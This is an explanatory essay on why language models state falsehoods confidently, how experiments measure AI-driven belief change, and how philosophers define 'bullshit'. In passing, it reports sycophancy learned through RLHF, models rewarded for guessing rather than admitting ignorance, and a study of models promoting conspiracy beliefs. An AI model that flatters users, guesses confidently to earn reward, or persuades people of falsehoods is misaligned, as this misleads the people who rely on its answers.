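# Language-model text produced without regard for truth, and its effect on what readers believe

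## How language models produce statements and how belief change is measured

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which people use to look up facts, settle arguments and get advice. Much of what these chatbots produce is accurate, but some of it is false, and the false statements tend to be worded as confidently as the true ones. Since 2020, a number of writers have called such text "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech whose producer is indifferent to whether it is true.

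In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model, then one of the strongest openly available, gave three different dates in three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Newer systems still make errors of this sort. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. More than one returned misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had already written about the claim.

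Exchanges like these raise the questions of what kind of speech a false birthday is and how such text affects readers' beliefs. A false birthday does not look like a lie, since nothing suggests that the model represented some other date as the true one, or like an honest mistake, since the user had asked for an answer only if the model knew. Researchers have mostly studied the effect on beliefs with models instructed to persuade, sometimes with permission to lie. Nobody instructed DeepSeek-V3 to persuade anyone, so applying those results to a model that is merely wrong requires care.

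### From predicted text to a stated fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so it raises the probability of a popular falsehood as much as that of a truth that appears equally often in similar contexts.

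Cleaning the falsehoods out of the training text would help, but Kalai and colleagues show that it would not be enough. Consider a person whose birthday the text mentions once or never. A model that has learned what birthday sentences look like, without learning this date, will spread its probability over many dates, and 364 of the 365 are wrong. Their general argument connects producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, in which the model's own probabilities do the sorting: anything above a certain threshold counts as valid. Then

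err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, err_sort is the share of test items sorted wrongly, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text they make up. The factor of two arises because half the test items are valid and half are errors. An error sorted as valid has too much of the model's probability, and when a valid statement falls below the threshold, the probability it should have had goes mostly to errors, because there are so many more of them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so the bound gives a meaningful minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once,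 a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The result does not make false statements inevitable. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never make one, though it would be a very poor model of human text. Other researchers have proved that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, a result that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the main explanations of false output. Much of the apparent conflict between these results seems to depend on whether declining to answer counts as a failure.

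A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions well, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare candidate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Raters value accuracy when they can detect it, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in a model's output. But RLHF optimises for approval rather than accuracy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that the reward model learns this preference. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the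 user regardless of accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how far training for user satisfaction weakens the link between what a model claims and what it represents as true.

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a software patch that must pass a set of tests. This training does reward correctness, and it improves performance. It is a large part of how developers produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and counts letters reliably.

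But most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked automatically, and grading answers only as right or wrong encourages guessing. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, giving it scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues make this point about the benchmarks on which developers compete, and nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The same problem arises when such a grade is used as the training reward. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With t at 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right scores zero on average (0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0), and a less certain answer scores worse than "I don't know".

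None of these steps guarantees a true sentence, but models do carry some information about truth. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reviews research showing that larger models give reasonably calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers they rate at 70% are right roughly 70% of the time. Later training can disturb this. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. A model can therefore contain a decent estimate of what is true and still produce a sentence that doesn't reflect it. This possibility distinguishes indifference to truth from ignorance, which is why philosophers have cared about what to call these errors.

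### Names for the error

Hallucination is the usual word for a fluent model statement that is false or unsupported. Some researchers count any statement without a basis in the training text or the user's prompt, while Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods. Hallucination is a property of a statement, whereas sycophancy is a tendency of a model. A sycophantic model can hallucinate, for example by inventing a source to support the user's opinion, but its flattering answers may also happen to be true.

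The label "bullshit", a rival to "hallucination", was applied to language models before ChatGPT. Raphaël Millière connected Frankfurt's idea with GPT-3 in Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020). In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the label to it in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, because developers train such models to produce plausible text rather than true statements. They added that the models seemed to pick up some ability to discern truth during training. In April 2023, Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu objected in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* that "hallucination" implies perception and malfunction, and they attributed the intent behind the bullshit to the designers rather than the machine.

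Those judgments were about the chatbots of the time. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting", arguing that these metaphors do not help anyone understand factual errors.

### How an experiment measures a change of belief

Researchers can measure how model-written text changes what readers believe, and most of the experiments share a design. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had the model GPT-4 Turbo condense each description into one statement. Participants rated that statement from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). In the first experiment, a random 60% then had a three-round conversation in which the model argued against the theory,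 while the other 40%, the control group, talked with the model about a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the statement again. Because assignment was random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation they had.

Suppose the average rating rises from 50 to 60 in the treated group and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The persuasive effect is (60 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 9 percentage points. The control group's change is subtracted because one point of the treated group's rise would have happened without the message.

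Belief ratings change even in control groups. People rarely give exactly the same rating twice, and selecting people with high ratings biases the change downward. The conspiracy experiments admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Some of them were slightly more convinced than usual at that moment, so their next rating tends to be lower, a pattern called regression to the mean. In a later experiment, reported in *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that ratings fell by an average of 14.6 points after a debunking conversation and 1.4 points after a control chat about cats and dogs, firefighters or American medicine. Without the control result, a critic could attribute some unknown part of the 14.6-point fall to selection.

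Studies differ in design, which affects how their results compare. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured British adults' agreement with political positions, so their scale covers opinions as well as beliefs about facts. They define the effect as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, statistically adjusted for initial ratings. In the invented example, that is 60 − 51, again 9. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, left out a no-conversation control group because earlier work had found almost no change among controls. Their main figures therefore compare ratings before and after the conversation, and a point or so of the change may not be due to the conversation.

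Dropouts can also bias the comparison, because random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if participants stay. In the *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of those in the debunking conversation left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of controls. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that no dropout had changed their belief, and still found an effect of about 12.5 points.

A change in percentage points is also different from a percentage change. In the first experiment of 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group. The report also gives the treated group's fall as 21% of its starting level.

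An average shift of 10 points does not show how many people changed their minds. The average would be the same if everyone moved by 10 points or if one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the rest did not move at all. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look at individuals. In *Just the Facts*, among people who began above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it after the debunking conversation, compared with 1.5% of controls. In a companion experiment with an average fall of 10.9 points, the share was 16.5%. This measure is also crude, because a fall from 51 to 49 counts as a crossing but a fall from 95 to 55 does not.

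Two groups can have similar average changes in belief but different proportions of people whose beliefs change a lot. Costello and colleagues had a model argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points among those who heard the case for it and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against, with no significant difference in size. However, 16% of those who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for.

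Ratings measure how far people's beliefs moved, but not whether the model moved them with accurate claims. The conversations contain far too many claims for people to check by hand, so Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out every fact-checkable claim, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to any sources it had used. Counting the extracted claims also gives claim density, the number of checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation.

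To check the model's ratings, the team had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the messages. The model's accuracy scores correlated with the professionals' average at 0.84, and its claim counts at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. This is good agreement, but it shows only that the model and the professionals ranked the messages similarly. A model that scored every message ten points too high for accuracy would correlate just as well. The team also chose messages that covered the whole range from inaccurate to accurate, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical sample would. All 198 messages came from a single persuading model, itself a version of GPT-4o.

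Costello and colleagues used a similar method with a different web-connected model, from the company Perplexity, on 95,707 claims. Hackenburg's team counts a claim as accurate if it scores above 50, while Costello's counts a claim as false only if it scores below 40. A claim rated 45 is therefore inaccurate in Hackenburg's study but not false in Costello's, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

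## Frankfurt's account: speech indifferent to truth

Whether a claim is bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, depends on the speaker's attitude to the truth, so even a fully accurate claim may be bullshit. Fact-checkers can rate a claim's accuracy without knowing anything about the speaker, but that rating doesn't show whether the claim is bullshit. Frankfurt published this account as an essay in 1986, and it became a surprise bestseller when Princeton University Press reissued it as a small book in 2005.

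Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, starts from the philosopher Max Black's definition of humbug as misrepresenting one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes in a way that deceives people but stops short of lying. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about the country's origins and mission. He doesn't much care what they believe about American history, and he isn't lying, because he isn't trying to give them beliefs about it that he thinks are false.

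Frankfurt thinks Black's definition fits the orator but misses what is essential to bullshit. He looks for it in a story told by Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. Pascal was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out, and she told Wittgenstein that she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that the exchange went quite like this, and he calls the reaction, as Pascal tells it, absurdly intolerant, but he thinks he can see what the objection was. As Wittgenstein saw it, Pascal described her feeling without caring whether the description was correct. She wasn't lying, because she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless mistake, because that happens to people who are trying to be accurate. Frankfurt regards this "indifference to how things really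 are" as the essence of bullshit.

People who are indifferent to truth may still work hard on what they say. Some of Frankfurt's clearest cases come from advertising and public relations, where people use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word right. The philosopher Kotzee makes the same point about the orator, who may work carefully on the style of a speech without caring whether it is true.

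A man who lies about the money in his pocket misrepresents both the money and his belief about it. Frankfurt's bullshitter need not misrepresent either, since what he says may be true and he may believe it. But he does misrepresent his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to when he speaks. He seems to be telling people how things are, but he is trying neither to report the truth nor to hide it. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be a perfect copy of the real thing and is objectionable only because of how it was made.

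### What a speaker must do to count as a bullshitter

Frankfurt never gave necessary and sufficient conditions for bullshit, and he warned that any set would be somewhat arbitrary. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, extracts two conditions from the essay: the speaker doesn't care whether the assertion is true, and the speaker tries to hide this from the audience. Frankfurt also suggests that the words must serve some further aim. He writes that the bullshitter picks his statements out, or makes them up, "to suit his purpose", and that a motive unrelated to the facts controls what he says. The orator wants to look patriotic, and Pascal probably just wanted to sound colourful or good-humoured.

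Concealment matters to Frankfurt because it separates bullshit from a bull session, an informal conversation in which people try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound. The participants aren't committed to what they say, but they all know this, so nobody is pretending and Frankfurt doesn't count it as bullshit.

Pascal's remark fits the concealment condition badly, because she wasn't obviously hiding anything. Wittgenstein objected only because he took a figure of speech as a serious report. The remark is one of the essay's two main examples, and it clearly shows indifference to truth but may not involve concealment. Yet Frankfurt also writes that the bullshitter "necessarily" tries to deceive people about his enterprise. To address this, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only the indifference,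 from hard bullshit, which also requires the attempt to mislead.

These conditions all concern the speaker's state of mind. In *Further into Bullshit*, Cohen reads Frankfurt as holding that a bullshitting intention is both necessary and sufficient for bullshit, and points out that this is why Frankfurt can call a true statement bullshit.

### Four sellers and a blank data sheet

Suppose a buyer asks whether a phone supports 5G, a standard for fast mobile networks. The seller checks the data sheet and finds the entry blank. Four sellers might respond as follows.

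| Seller | What the seller believes | Reply | Reason for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Has no idea either way | "I don't know, but I can check" | It is accurate |
| Mistaken | The phone has 5G (the seller is thinking of a newer model) | "Yes" | The seller thinks it is true |
| Lying | The phone lacks 5G (a customer returned one last week for that reason) | "Yes" | The seller wants the buyer to believe something the seller thinks is false |
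| Bullshitting | Has no idea and no interest | "Yes" | It will close the sale |

Three of the four sellers give the same answer, and a trusting buyer would form the same belief from any of them. Learning whether the phone has 5G wouldn't tell the buyer which seller had answered. If the phone does have 5G, the third seller has told the truth while trying to mislead. Some accounts of lying count this as a lie and others don't. The fourth seller's "Yes" is also true in that case, but it is still bullshit.

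The honest but mistaken seller and the bullshitting seller have the same information, so ignorance alone can't explain the difference between them. The difference shows when that information changes. If the manufacturer sends a new data sheet showing that the phone lacks 5G, the honest seller will start saying "No", while the bullshitting seller will keep saying "Yes", at least until refunds become a problem.

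Frankfurt thinks bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. A shop that forbids its staff to say "I don't know" creates such circumstances. Frankfurt's own examples are public figures who have to speak at length on subjects they know little about, and citizens of a democracy, who are commonly expected to have opinions about everything.

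### Whether bullshit is worse for truth than lying

The essay's best-known claim is that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". The argument for it can be set out in steps:

1. Honest speakers and liars both let their beliefs about the facts guide what they say. A liar has to think he knows the truth in order to say something else.
2. Bullshitters don't do this. For them, the falsity of a statement is no reason to make it and no reason not to.
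3. People who keep making assertions while attending only to what suits them may weaken or lose the habit of attending to how things are.
4. Lying doesn't tend to weaken that habit in the same way, because a liar responds to the facts as he understands them.
5. Therefore bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying.

Frankfurt's claim about habit is a psychological prediction, and he offers no evidence for it. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, finds it far-fetched. Reitsma imagines Edwina, who helps make a television advertisement suggesting that a weight-loss pill is safe, though she has never wondered whether it is. She may still care a great deal about the truth in other areas, such as baseball trivia or constitutional law. She also has to work hard to find out what her audience will believe, because the advertisement will fail if she gets that wrong. Bullshitting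 for a living therefore gives her a reason to stay alert to some facts. Reitsma grants that a few people do lose touch with reality in the way Frankfurt fears, but thinks people like Edwina are far more common.

Even if the prediction were correct, the conclusion would need further argument. A weaker grip on the facts harms the speaker first, whereas "enemy of the truth" suggests harm to what everybody believes. Suppose half of the phones with a blank entry have 5G. A seller who says "Yes" about all of them without looking is right half the time. A well-informed liar lies only about phones that lack 5G, so his lies are always false. A single lie is therefore more likely than a single unchecked "Yes" to leave the buyer with a false belief.

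Frankfurt would need a premise about how common bullshit is to reach a conclusion about its effect on listeners, and his essay offers some support for one. A liar has to fit his falsehood into the truths around it, while a bullshitter can make up the surroundings as well. People also tend to be outraged by lies but tolerate bullshit. If bullshit is easier to produce and is punished less, there may be much more of it than lying, and it could do more harm in total. But that is a guess about how common each is. Frankfurt says nobody can be sure that there is relatively more bullshit now than at other times, and Reitsma adds that most deceivers both lie and bullshit, which makes it hard to say which did the damage.

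Frankfurt's claim may not depend on consequences. He writes that the liar defies the authority of the truth while the bullshitter "pays no attention to it at all", and that this makes bullshit the greater enemy of the truth. Read this way, the claim compares two attitudes, so counting false beliefs can't refute it. But then it is unclear why ignoring the truth should be worse than deliberately working against it. The lying seller knows he is sending the buyer home with the wrong phone, and many people would judge him more harshly than the seller who didn't bother to find out.

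Frankfurt's sequel, *On Truth* (2006), defends an assumption behind his whole argument, that truth is worth caring about. The San Antonio Current review *If art is a lie then tell me a tale* calls it more of a prequel and notes that its main purpose is not to define truth. According to the summary *“On Bullshit” and “On Truth,” by Harry Frankfurt*, on the site GreaterWrong, the book takes the distinction between true and false for granted and considers the objection that civilisation has survived plenty of bullshit. Part of Frankfurt's answer is that truth is useful and that societies can't do without it. This supports the case against lying as much as the case against bullshit, so it doesn't help show which is worse.

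### Counterexamples and Frankfurt's replies

The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that some bullshitters care a great deal about saying only true things. Cova quotes one of his cases, in which an interviewer asks a politician whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support Roe v. Wade, the ruling that then protected abortion rights in the United States. She opposes abortion, but she doesn't want to lose voters who disagree or be caught in a falsehood. So she replies that there are many things to consider, that the Court is a venerable institution, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. Carson counts this as bullshit, even though she was careful to say nothing false.

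Others don't share the intuition. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, agrees with the linguist Jörg Meibauer that evasion is a different kind of misleading speech, but admits that neither side has a conclusive argument. A defender of Frankfurt might instead say that the politician is indifferent to whether her words answer the question. That seems right, but it replaces Frankfurt's indifference to truth with indifference to relevance.

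Cova's own examples are harder to set aside, because they do answer the question. In one, a menu describes fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". The writer made sure that the name matched the dish and would never have used it for venison. One could reply that the writer cares about accuracy only for fear of angry customers. Cova answers that requiring people to care about accuracy for its own sake would make the definition far too broad, because it would also cover a student who gives correct exam answers only to get a good grade, and nearly everyone who lies for a practical reason.

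These cases probably show that Frankfurt described one important kind of bullshit and that people use the word for others too. Cohen proposed a second kind, hopelessly unclear text, which doesn't depend on the writer's attitude, and Reitsma notes that Frankfurt agreed it existed. Several later definitions drop indifference altogether.

The concealment condition also has counterexamples. Suppose a student who hasn't revised fills a page in an exam with padding, knowing that the examiner will recognise it but hoping for a mark or two. The student doesn't care whether the page is true and doesn't expect to fool anyone, yet it seems natural to call this bullshitting. Frankfurt could reply, as his remarks on bull sessions suggest, that talk without pretence isn't bullshit. That reply is less convincing here, because an exam calls for real answers and the student has handed in the padding as one.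 If the student is bullshitting openly, then concealment is common among bullshitters but not essential, and speech is bullshit mainly because the speaker is indifferent to its truth.

The third difficulty is that a liar can also be indifferent to truth. In the 1986 essay, the liar pays attention to the facts and the bullshitter doesn't, which makes it sound as though nobody could be both. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) describe an orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree after research has convinced her it is false. She is lying on their definition, because she asserts something she believes to be false. But she is also bullshitting, because she tells the story only to look patriotic and would have told it whether or not it was true.

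Frankfurt conceded the point in a 2002 reply to Cohen, which Stokke and Fallis quote. He presumed that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what is true, which makes their advertisements bullshit. When they also know that the truth is unfavourable, they are "not merely bullshitting but telling lies as well".

This concession makes the lying phone seller harder to classify, since he too may have said "Yes" only to make a sale. In a similar case from Stokke and Fallis, Louise wants to sell an umbrella to Tom, who is going to Chicago. She tells him it always rains there at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. By their test, if she would have said the same thing for the same reason had she believed it, the truth isn't guiding her, and she is bullshitting as well as lying. They contrast her with Jerry, who gets out of a dinner invitation by inventing a dinner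 with his mother. Jerry is only lying, because if he really had been seeing his mother, he would have said so because it was true.

By this test, the lying seller is also a bullshitter if he would still have said "Yes" purely to make the sale had he believed the phone had 5G. Stokke and Fallis admit that the test is open to challenge, since perhaps Louise, too, would have been reporting a fact if she had believed what she said. In a 2017 paper, they had classed people like her only as liars. The overlap between lying and bullshitting also weakens the argument that bullshit is the greater enemy of truth. That argument assumed that liars' beliefs about the facts guide what they say, which isn't true of liars who would have said the same thing whatever they believed.

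### A definition in symbols

Computer scientists have tried to define bullshit formally, partly so that software agents can deal with untrustworthy sources. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews these attempts. The earliest definition of bullshit in the review, which Martin Caminada proposed in 2009, is

C_i p ∧ ¬B_i p ∧ ¬B_i ¬p

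Here C_i p means that speaker i communicates the statement p, B_i p means that i believes p, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, the speaker says p without believing either that p is true or that it is false. Caminada's formula for lying is C_i p ∧ B_i ¬p, so a liar says p and believes that p is false. These formulas classify the phone sellers correctly and leave open whether p is true, as Frankfurt's account requires.

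But having no belief is different from not caring. A quiz contestant who guesses a date may have no belief about whether it is right and still care very much, so the contestant fits the formula without being a bullshitter. The formula also leaves out people it should include. The orator who tells the cherry-tree story believes it is false, and another orator might say that God guided the founders and idly believe it, yet both are bullshitting. Frankfurt says only that bullshit "requires no such conviction" about the truth, so a bullshitter may lack a belief but need not. Reitsma thinks this contradicts Frankfurt's claim that indifference is the essence of bullshit, but the two claims are consistent because a person can have a belief about whether a claim is true and still not care.

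Caminada's formula has no term for concealment. Chiaki Sakama and colleagues came closer in 2010 with a definition of "intentional bullshit", which adds the term I_i B_j p, meaning that the speaker intends the hearer j to believe p. This fits the phone seller, who wants the buyer to believe that the phone has 5G, but not the Fourth of July orator, who doesn't care what the audience believes about the founders and wants to hide something about himself. Barry O'Neill's earlier work on lying has a better term for concealment, I_i B_j B_i p, meaning that the speaker intends the hearer to believe that the speaker believes p. Adding it to Caminada's formula would exclude the quiz contestant, who isn't pretending to know.

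The further aim would still be missing. Heidenreich, borrowing an example from Sakama's team, describes an adviser who is paid by the length of a report and fills it with statements he has no view about. The report is bullshit because he would have written the same pages whatever the facts were. A formula about one statement and one set of beliefs can't express this, because it requires comparing cases, such as what a seller says about phones he believes have 5G and what he says about phones he believes don't.

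## Rival definitions and related kinds of misleading text

Like Frankfurt's essay, the formulas for bullshit all describe the speaker's state of mind. Other philosophers define bullshit by the text itself, by how a speaker handles a question or the evidence, or by how a speaker treats an audience. Zubia Landa (2025) points out in *On bullshit and lies* that philosophers haven't settled on one definition. The choice matters for language models because some definitions fit only a producer with a mind, while a critic can apply others by reading the text or finding out how it was produced.

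### Text that nobody can make clear

The political philosopher Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, starts from the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s two senses of the noun "bullshit": "nonsense, rubbish" and "trivial or insincere talk or writing". He thinks Frankfurt described something close to the second, and he wants to describe the first, which he finds mainly in academic books. On his definition, a text is bullshit if it is unclear and any clear rewrite would be unrecognisable as a version of the original. He calls this "unclarifiable unclarity". He adds that the text must also fail to suggest anything worth thinking about, so that the definition excludes good poetry.

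Cohen's definition works best for honest writers. He quotes a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar about "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history", and calls it a paradigm of bullshit, though he says he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. The two judgments can't both be true under Frankfurt's account. Cohen also points out that people defend Hegel against the charge of bullshit by trying to show that his sentences make sense, and proof that he cared about the truth wouldn't help.

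Cohen proposes that a text is unclear if adding or removing a "not" leaves it exactly as plausible as before. Briciu objects that this test narrows Cohen's category to outright nonsense. As worded, though, the test also counts some clear sentences as unclear. A buyer who knows nothing about a phone will find "It supports 5G" and "It doesn't support 5G" equally plausible. Cohen's explanation of the test works better. He says that a reader who would react the same way to a statement and its negation hasn't grasped the statement. The buyer would react differently, buying the phone in one case but not the other.

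A more basic weakness is that Cohen declines to say what "clear" means. Frankfurt replied that this left Cohen "hoist by [his] own petard", as Prospect reports. He also argued that many of Cohen's examples can be stated clearly and then turn out to be trite. The definition doesn't cover the bullshitting phone seller, whose "Yes" is clear. Cohen would accept that, because he regards his kind of bullshit and Frankfurt's as different things. He also says a text can be bullshit because its arguments are hopeless in their logic or use of evidence, or because it offers speculation that can't be checked, such as the claim that people think about sex much more than they did a century ago.

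Cova also judges the product, but counts a claim as bullshit if it seems interesting at first and closer inspection shows that it isn't. This definition covers the menu's "fisherman's hodgepodge", and also a CV that describes two months of typing survey answers into a spreadsheet as responsibility for "data management, integration and integrity". Both are clear enough when read carefully, so Cohen's definition would not cover them.

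### Indifference to the question under discussion

Stokke and Fallis treat conversation as a joint inquiry into how things are, which people divide into smaller questions such as when the bus leaves. Under their 2017 definition, a speaker bullshits about a question if and only if she offers an answer to it and is concerned neither to give an answer that her evidence supports nor to give one that her evidence counts against. The second half of the condition is meant to exclude most liars, who want the inquiry to end in a particular answer that they believe is false.

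Stokke's example of a wishful thinker shows the advantage of the 2017 definition over Frankfurt's. Lisa and her friends are planning a fishing trip, and one friend says she hopes the fishing is good. Lisa has no idea whether it is, but she excitedly says it's outstanding. She would love this to be true, so she is hardly indifferent to its truth, yet many people would call the remark bullshit. It also counts as bullshit under the 2017 definition, because she didn't fit her claim to her evidence.

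The definition also covers what people imply. In an example from Whitcomb's *Bullshit Questions*, someone hears that Billy is a good philosophy student, pauses for a long time and says that Billy's written work has had good penmanship. The remark implies that Billy is bad at philosophy. If the speaker doesn't care whether that is true, the remark is bullshit by implication, even if the speaker took care to be right about the penmanship.

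Stokke and Fallis's 2017 definition counts some remarks that seem innocent as bullshit. Cova describes Bob, whose illness gives him very good days and very bad ones. Bob is tired of people asking how he is, so he always says "fine" without thinking about it. By this definition he is bullshitting, and so is almost everyone who gives that answer out of habit. The definition also leaves out some cases. Stokke and Fallis admit that they can't account for every honest person who spreads bullshit, since such people may be trying hard to answer the question correctly.

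### Carelessness about evidence

Briciu's definition is meant to cover those people. Under it, a speaker bullshits if and only if they say or imply something while being careless about the evidence for it. By carelessness, Briciu means failing to take the care one ought to take, which doesn't require any particular attitude. For example, a person may dread passing on a virus and still forget to take precautions.

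The definition draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers in a cooperative conversation should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. For Briciu, how much evidence is adequate depends on the subject and the setting, not on what the speaker thinks. A reliable newspaper is enough for recounting a quarrel between two parties, but a verdict on a scientific hypothesis has to meet the standards of the field.

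Neither Frankfurt's account nor the inquiry-based one applies to a parent who researches vaccines online, concludes that they cause autism and tells anyone who asks. She believes her claim and wants others to know the truth. Many people would still call the claim bullshit, and Briciu can explain why. The philosopher Michael Wreen describes a similar case, in which an inventor tours the United States lecturing on a system for beating casinos. The system is full of silly errors, but he sincerely thinks it is flawless.

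Cova's main objection to defining bullshit by a speaker's lack of care uses the example of John, who trusts television documentaries and repeats what they say. In one version, he hears in a documentary that homeopathy can cure cancer. In the other, he hears that it doesn't work. John takes the same care both times, so the definition has to classify both claims the same way, although only the first sounds like bullshit. Briciu could reply that trusting a documentary is careful enough for casual conversation, but then John's claim about cancer isn't bullshit. If it isn't careful enough, much of what people say is bullshit. Briciu partly accepts this, granting that everyone is sometimes careless with evidence.

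### Too little concern for the audience

Kenyon and Saul write in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech* that a speaker bullshits towards an audience when indifferent to whether the speech gives that audience a basis for believing truths. Such a speaker neither tries to provide that basis, as an honest speaker does, nor tries to keep the audience from some truth, as a deceiver does.

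This definition drops Frankfurt's requirement of concealment, so it can cover a 2019 interview with Boris Johnson, who was then campaigning to become British prime minister. Johnson said he relaxed by turning old wine crates into model buses and painting happy passengers on them. He surely knew whether this was true, but Kenyon and Saul find it hard to imagine that he cared whether anyone believed him, and he made no great effort to hide this indifference.

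The definition is less convincing in some other cases. For example, a student who has plagiarised an essay tells the dean that he didn't, because the dean punishes only those who confess. Kenyon and Saul count the denial as bullshit because the student isn't trying to change the dean's mind, but many people would call it a bald-faced lie.

Kenyon and Saul also hold that one remark can be bullshit towards one audience and not another. Donald Trump told the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, that the United States had a trade deficit with Canada, and later said he hadn't known whether it did. Kenyon and Saul think he was bullshitting towards Trudeau, who would have known the figures, but deceiving his own supporters, whom he may have wanted to believe the claim. By their definition, however, he was probably bullshitting towards his supporters as well, because wanting to be believed is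 different from caring whether the audience ends up with the truth. Kenyon and Saul themselves treat as a central case of bullshitting a used-car salesman who wants customers to believe whatever he says but doesn't care whether it is true.

### Which definitions need a mind

Fisher (2024) observes that the inquiry-based, evidence-based and audience-based definitions all assume that bullshitters have mental states. However, they depend on a mind to different degrees. The inquiry-based definition concerns someone who has evidence and could care what it supports, while the audience-based one concerns someone who could have aims for other people's beliefs. Neither applies to a mindless program unless a complete absence of concern counts as indifference.

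Briciu's definition doesn't require settling what a speaker was thinking, because an omission can show in how a claim was produced. For example, an investigator can find out whether a salesperson opened the data sheet, or whether a chatbot searched for a source before naming one. But only someone who ought to have taken care can be careless, so a broken thermometer that gives wrong readings isn't careless. With a chatbot, the careless party might be the company that released it. Zubia Landa's own proposal raises a similar problem, since it defines bullshitters by their indifference to the responsibility that speakers usually bear for what they say.

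Cohen defines bullshit by features of the text alone. He considers this a practical advantage, and advises critics to attack "the product, which is visible, and not the process, which is not". A reader could call a chatbot's paragraph bullshit in Cohen's sense without having any view about machine minds. But the three false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 produced would not qualify, because a date such as 3 July is clear.

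### Four forms of misleading text

Carl Bergstrom, who co-wrote the Undark article on ChatGPT, and Jevin West take a more practical approach in *Calling Bullshit* (2020), a book largely about techniques that mislead people. Cova mentions their examples of graphs that are literally true but present the data deceptively. Liang and colleagues adapt four forms of misleading text from Bergstrom and West, look for them in chatbot answers, and illustrate them with text from GPT-4o-mini.

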